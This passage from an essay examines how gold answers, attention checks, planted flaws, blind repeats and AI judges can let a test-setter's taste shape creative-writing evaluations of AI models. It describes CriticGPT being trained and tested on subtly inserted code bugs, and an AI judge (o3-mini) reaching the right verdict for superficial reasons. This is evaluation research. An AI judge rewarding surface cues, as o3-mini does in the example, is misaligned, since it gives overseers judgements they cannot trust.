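A candidate can score low through carelessness as well as through different taste. Someone who shares the setter's taste but chooses at random on four of every seven pairs will also match 65 per cent of the gold answers. Organisers need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

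### Pairs that nobody disputes

Such evidence can come from gold pairs so unequal that people of any taste would agree about them, as Hume expected of Milton and Ogilby. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends questions with highly certain answers. In one of its models, a rater either pays attention and chooses as an ideal rater would, or chooses at random. If 98 per cent of attentive raters would prefer one text, an attentive rater will match the gold answer 98 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent. If attentive raters would split evenly, both will match it half the time, so the question can't be used to tell them apart.

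Liu and colleagues also want gold questions to look like ordinary ones, presumably so that raters can't try hard only on the gold ones. In experiments with paid raters, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual checks, which tell raters to give a particular answer.

This largely removes the setter's taste from the exam, because careful people from both groups pass. But the results are then weak evidence of whose taste is finer. When Wu and colleagues later selected 107 harder pairs from TasteBench, only the visual pairs distinguished the AI models from one another.

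Choosing undisputed pairs can also reintroduce the setter's taste. Liu and colleagues select their questions with the help of a reward model trained on earlier raters' judgments. If those raters had passed the exam in our example, the model would predict 88 per cent agreement about plain and ornate prose, even though the applicants were evenly divided.

Attention tests suit projects that want to record different tastes, because a rater with unusual taste could pass them. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), attention tests made up 9.4 per cent of the tasks in the training phase, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Raters also had to justify their choices, and whoever audits the justifications may find unfamiliar reasons unconvincing.

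### Planted flaws

An organiser can also test candidates as the key on its leather thong tested Sancho's kinsmen, by putting a known flaw in a text and seeing who notices it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this method to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises other models' answers, mainly computer code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT.
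2. They described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. They checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, including whether each had caught the bug.

The contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about its other qualities. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, reviewed the altered code. They caught substantially fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did, though they typically spent about fifty minutes on each review.

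OpenAI did not use these bugs to screen raters, but an organiser easily could. Equivalent flaws in a story might be a character whose eyes change colour between chapters, or a letter that arrives before anyone posts it. Candidates who find them have read attentively and can follow a plot, and the organiser can check this without knowing whether the story is good.

Flaws of taste are harder to plant than bugs. If the organiser replaces a fresh comparison with a cliché, candidates who underline it show that they notice clichés, but not that the cliché makes the story worse. Detecting the leather and iron in the wine left the same question open. A bug makes a program fail or leaves it insecure, and McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because evaluating it is "crisp" compared with evaluating open-ended conversation. Testing whether candidates notice beauties is harder still. An organiser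 could delete the best line of a poem to see who notices the loss, but would first have to know which line was best.

Planted flaws may also differ from the ones raters meet at work. CriticGPT's training data contained mostly inserted bugs, which were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs earlier raters had found. It learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters chosen for spotting planted clichés might likewise fail to notice that a story is lifeless if it has no particular fault.

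The same experiments suggest a way to correct bad gold answers. CriticGPT reviewed many answers, mostly not about code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers substantially lower only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and it sometimes reports problems that don't exist. Still, people seem to miss flaws that they accept after reading a critique.

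A candidate who disagreed with a gold answer could likewise show the test-setter the fault they saw, much as Hume's good critic does with the bad one. If the setter could then see it too, the answer should change. But someone else should decide the appeal, because McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

### Repeats and rejected candidates

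Blind repeats, which exposed many inconsistent wine judges, can separate careless candidates from those with different taste. A careful candidate who disagrees with the setter should usually make the same choice when shown the same pair again. The candidate who guesses on four pairs in seven would repeat only about 59 per cent of their choices, if they guessed afresh each time. The organiser would have to wait or use many pairs, so that candidates forgot their first answers. A candidate who always picks the longer text would still do very well on this test, like the wine judge who weighed the bottles.

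Organisers can also check how much the exam changed the verdicts by keeping a comparison group, as OpenAI did with its unscreened raters. The most informative group would be people who failed. In our example, about 16 per cent of them share the setter's taste, compared with 88 per cent of those who passed. If both groups prefer the same story, the result probably doesn't depend on the setter's taste. If they disagree, organisers know that the exam matters for that pair, but not which group is right. The stories should be close in merit, unlike the outputs in OpenAI's comparison.

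### Verdicts already given in the world

A developer could avoid writing gold answers by using verdicts that people have already given for their own reasons. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million such judgments in a dataset called CreativePreferences, which has 42 prediction tasks across seven fields. For fiction, the data include readers' votes on stories written for Reddit prompts, follower counts on the serial-fiction site Royal Road, and the Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories.

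A screening exam could show candidates two stories written for the same Reddit prompt, ask which is better, and use readers' votes to set the gold answer. The developer's own taste would then have much less influence. Candidates who passed would have shown that they share those readers' preferences, which matters if the developer's customers have similar tastes.

The data also show a limit to screening people by how well they apply a written guide. Spangher and colleagues measured how often a model scores a more popular story above a less popular one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. For the Reddit stories, a model trained on the texts did so 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for a model given only scores on explicit criteria, such as whether the story sustains tension and whether its sentences read aloud smoothly. The criteria therefore captured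 16.5 of the text-trained model's 29.2 points above chance, or about 57 per cent. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 had raised the figure from 60.7 to 66.5 per cent, but adding more would probably not have helped much, because the estimated limit was 66.8.

If an exam tests only how well candidates apply such criteria, it misses over 40 per cent of what these readers predictably respond to. It may even exclude candidates who respond to what it misses. In an example from Spangher and colleagues, both models ranked the same 22 stories for a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The top story for the model trained on texts was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth. A candidate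 who preferred the first-person story would lose marks under the criteria.

We don't know which of those two stories readers would have preferred. In a separate test on stories that readers had voted on, the two models sometimes picked different favourites from the same group. When they disagreed and one of them had picked the readers' favourite, three times in five it was the model trained on texts.

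A good editor might write better criteria, since no expert wrote any for this study. AI models proposed some, and others came from existing rubrics and professional advice. An AI model also judged how well each story met them. For the Wigleaf list, the criteria did as well as the model trained on texts, perhaps because editors choose for reasons they can state. But both were only about 60 per cent accurate, so the trained model had found little in the editors' preferences that the criteria could have missed.

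A developer who uses the world's verdicts must still make some judgements of taste, such as whose verdicts to use, since readers' votes may favour different stories from an editor's list. Votes also reflect things other than quality. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more votes, a model may learn to favour the first person. Spangher and colleagues corrected for many such features, which they chose partly by asking an AI model whether each one reflected an item's context rather than its quality. Answering that question requires an idea of quality. Correcting for 70 features lowered the text-trained model's result on the Reddit stories to 73.7 per cent, still well above the 66.5 per cent for the criteria.

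### AI judges chosen by agreement

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use them to choose an AI judge, which then grades far more outputs than people could. Developers usually collect several human verdicts on each item, combine them into one gold answer, and pick the AI judge that matches the gold answers most often.

This can magnify the setter's taste. Suppose that three admitted raters from our example judge each pair of plain and ornate passages, and the setter prefers plain prose. Most of the raters would agree with the setter on about 96 per cent of the pairs. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree, the figure rises to 99.7 per cent. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers use human ratings of long texts, lists this kind of filtering as a way to improve reliability. An AI judge chosen this way would favour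 plain prose almost every time, although the original applicants were evenly divided. If it helped write the next exam, it would pass the setter's taste on to new raters.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on creative writing after discarding every example on which their three annotators disagreed, which left 207 of 350. The discarded examples may have included careless errors, but they probably also included many of the cases where taste matters most.

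Forcing raters to choose one answer creates another problem. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that when two answers seem reasonable, people and AI judges may choose between them differently. They compared five AI models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. Raters who like two poems equally face the same forced choice, although whether a comment is toxic is not a question of taste in art.

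An AI judge can also make the same choice as the raters for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for advertisements of under 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same set of advertisements as human experts. The experts and o3 objected that the other set never named the game and broke the length limit. But o3-mini cited the winning set's emoji, clearly labelled options and statement that it was under 100 characters.

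Training a judge only to match human verdicts reduced the share of the annotators' reasons that it also gave, from 24 to 17 per cent on the creative writing examples. Rewarding it for matching their reasons as well raised the share to 25 per cent. This is a sensible way to discourage shortcuts, but it ties the judge more closely to the chosen raters. If they all dislike ornate prose because the setter does, the judge will learn their objections too.

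Developers can't avoid the circle by relying on agreement among AI judges instead. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored how comprehensive the models' answers were. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the human raters' was only 0.09. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The low human agreement partly explains this, because a consensus among people who barely agree is hard to match. But the weak correlations also mean that the AI judges' agreement came largely from something they didn't share with the human raters.

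### When is the circle harmless?

The circle does little harm when a developer openly wants its own house taste. A magazine editor who can't read every submission may hire assistants who share the editor's taste. Testing applicants on stories the editor has already accepted or rejected is a good way to find them, and their opinions of new stories are then evidence of what the editor would think. Nobody has to believe that the magazine's taste is better than other people's, and readers who dislike it can buy another magazine.

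A company that trains a model to write in the company's own style is in the same position. Its gold answers record what it wants, so they can be wrong only where the setter was careless or would change the answer on a second reading. OpenAI's researchers came close to this view when they acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. Even so, a company should avoid exams that reject people for noticing something the setter missed.

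The circle becomes a serious problem when a developer presents the result as a measure of quality. Suppose that a benchmark's organisers prefer plain prose and select raters who share that preference. They could truthfully report that experts who had passed a demanding exam rated the outputs and agreed 78 per cent of the time. A reader would probably conclude that the winning model writes better, but the evidence shows only that its writing is closer to what the organisers like. Other developers trying to raise their scores would move their models towards the same style, and users who disliked it would find it harder to avoid than a magazine they disliked.

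The organisers could make the benchmark more informative by saying who wrote the gold answers and publishing how the rejected candidates rated the same outputs. If a model won with both groups, the exam probably wouldn't explain its success. If it won only with the raters who passed, users could look at a few disputed pairs and decide which group's taste was closer to their own.
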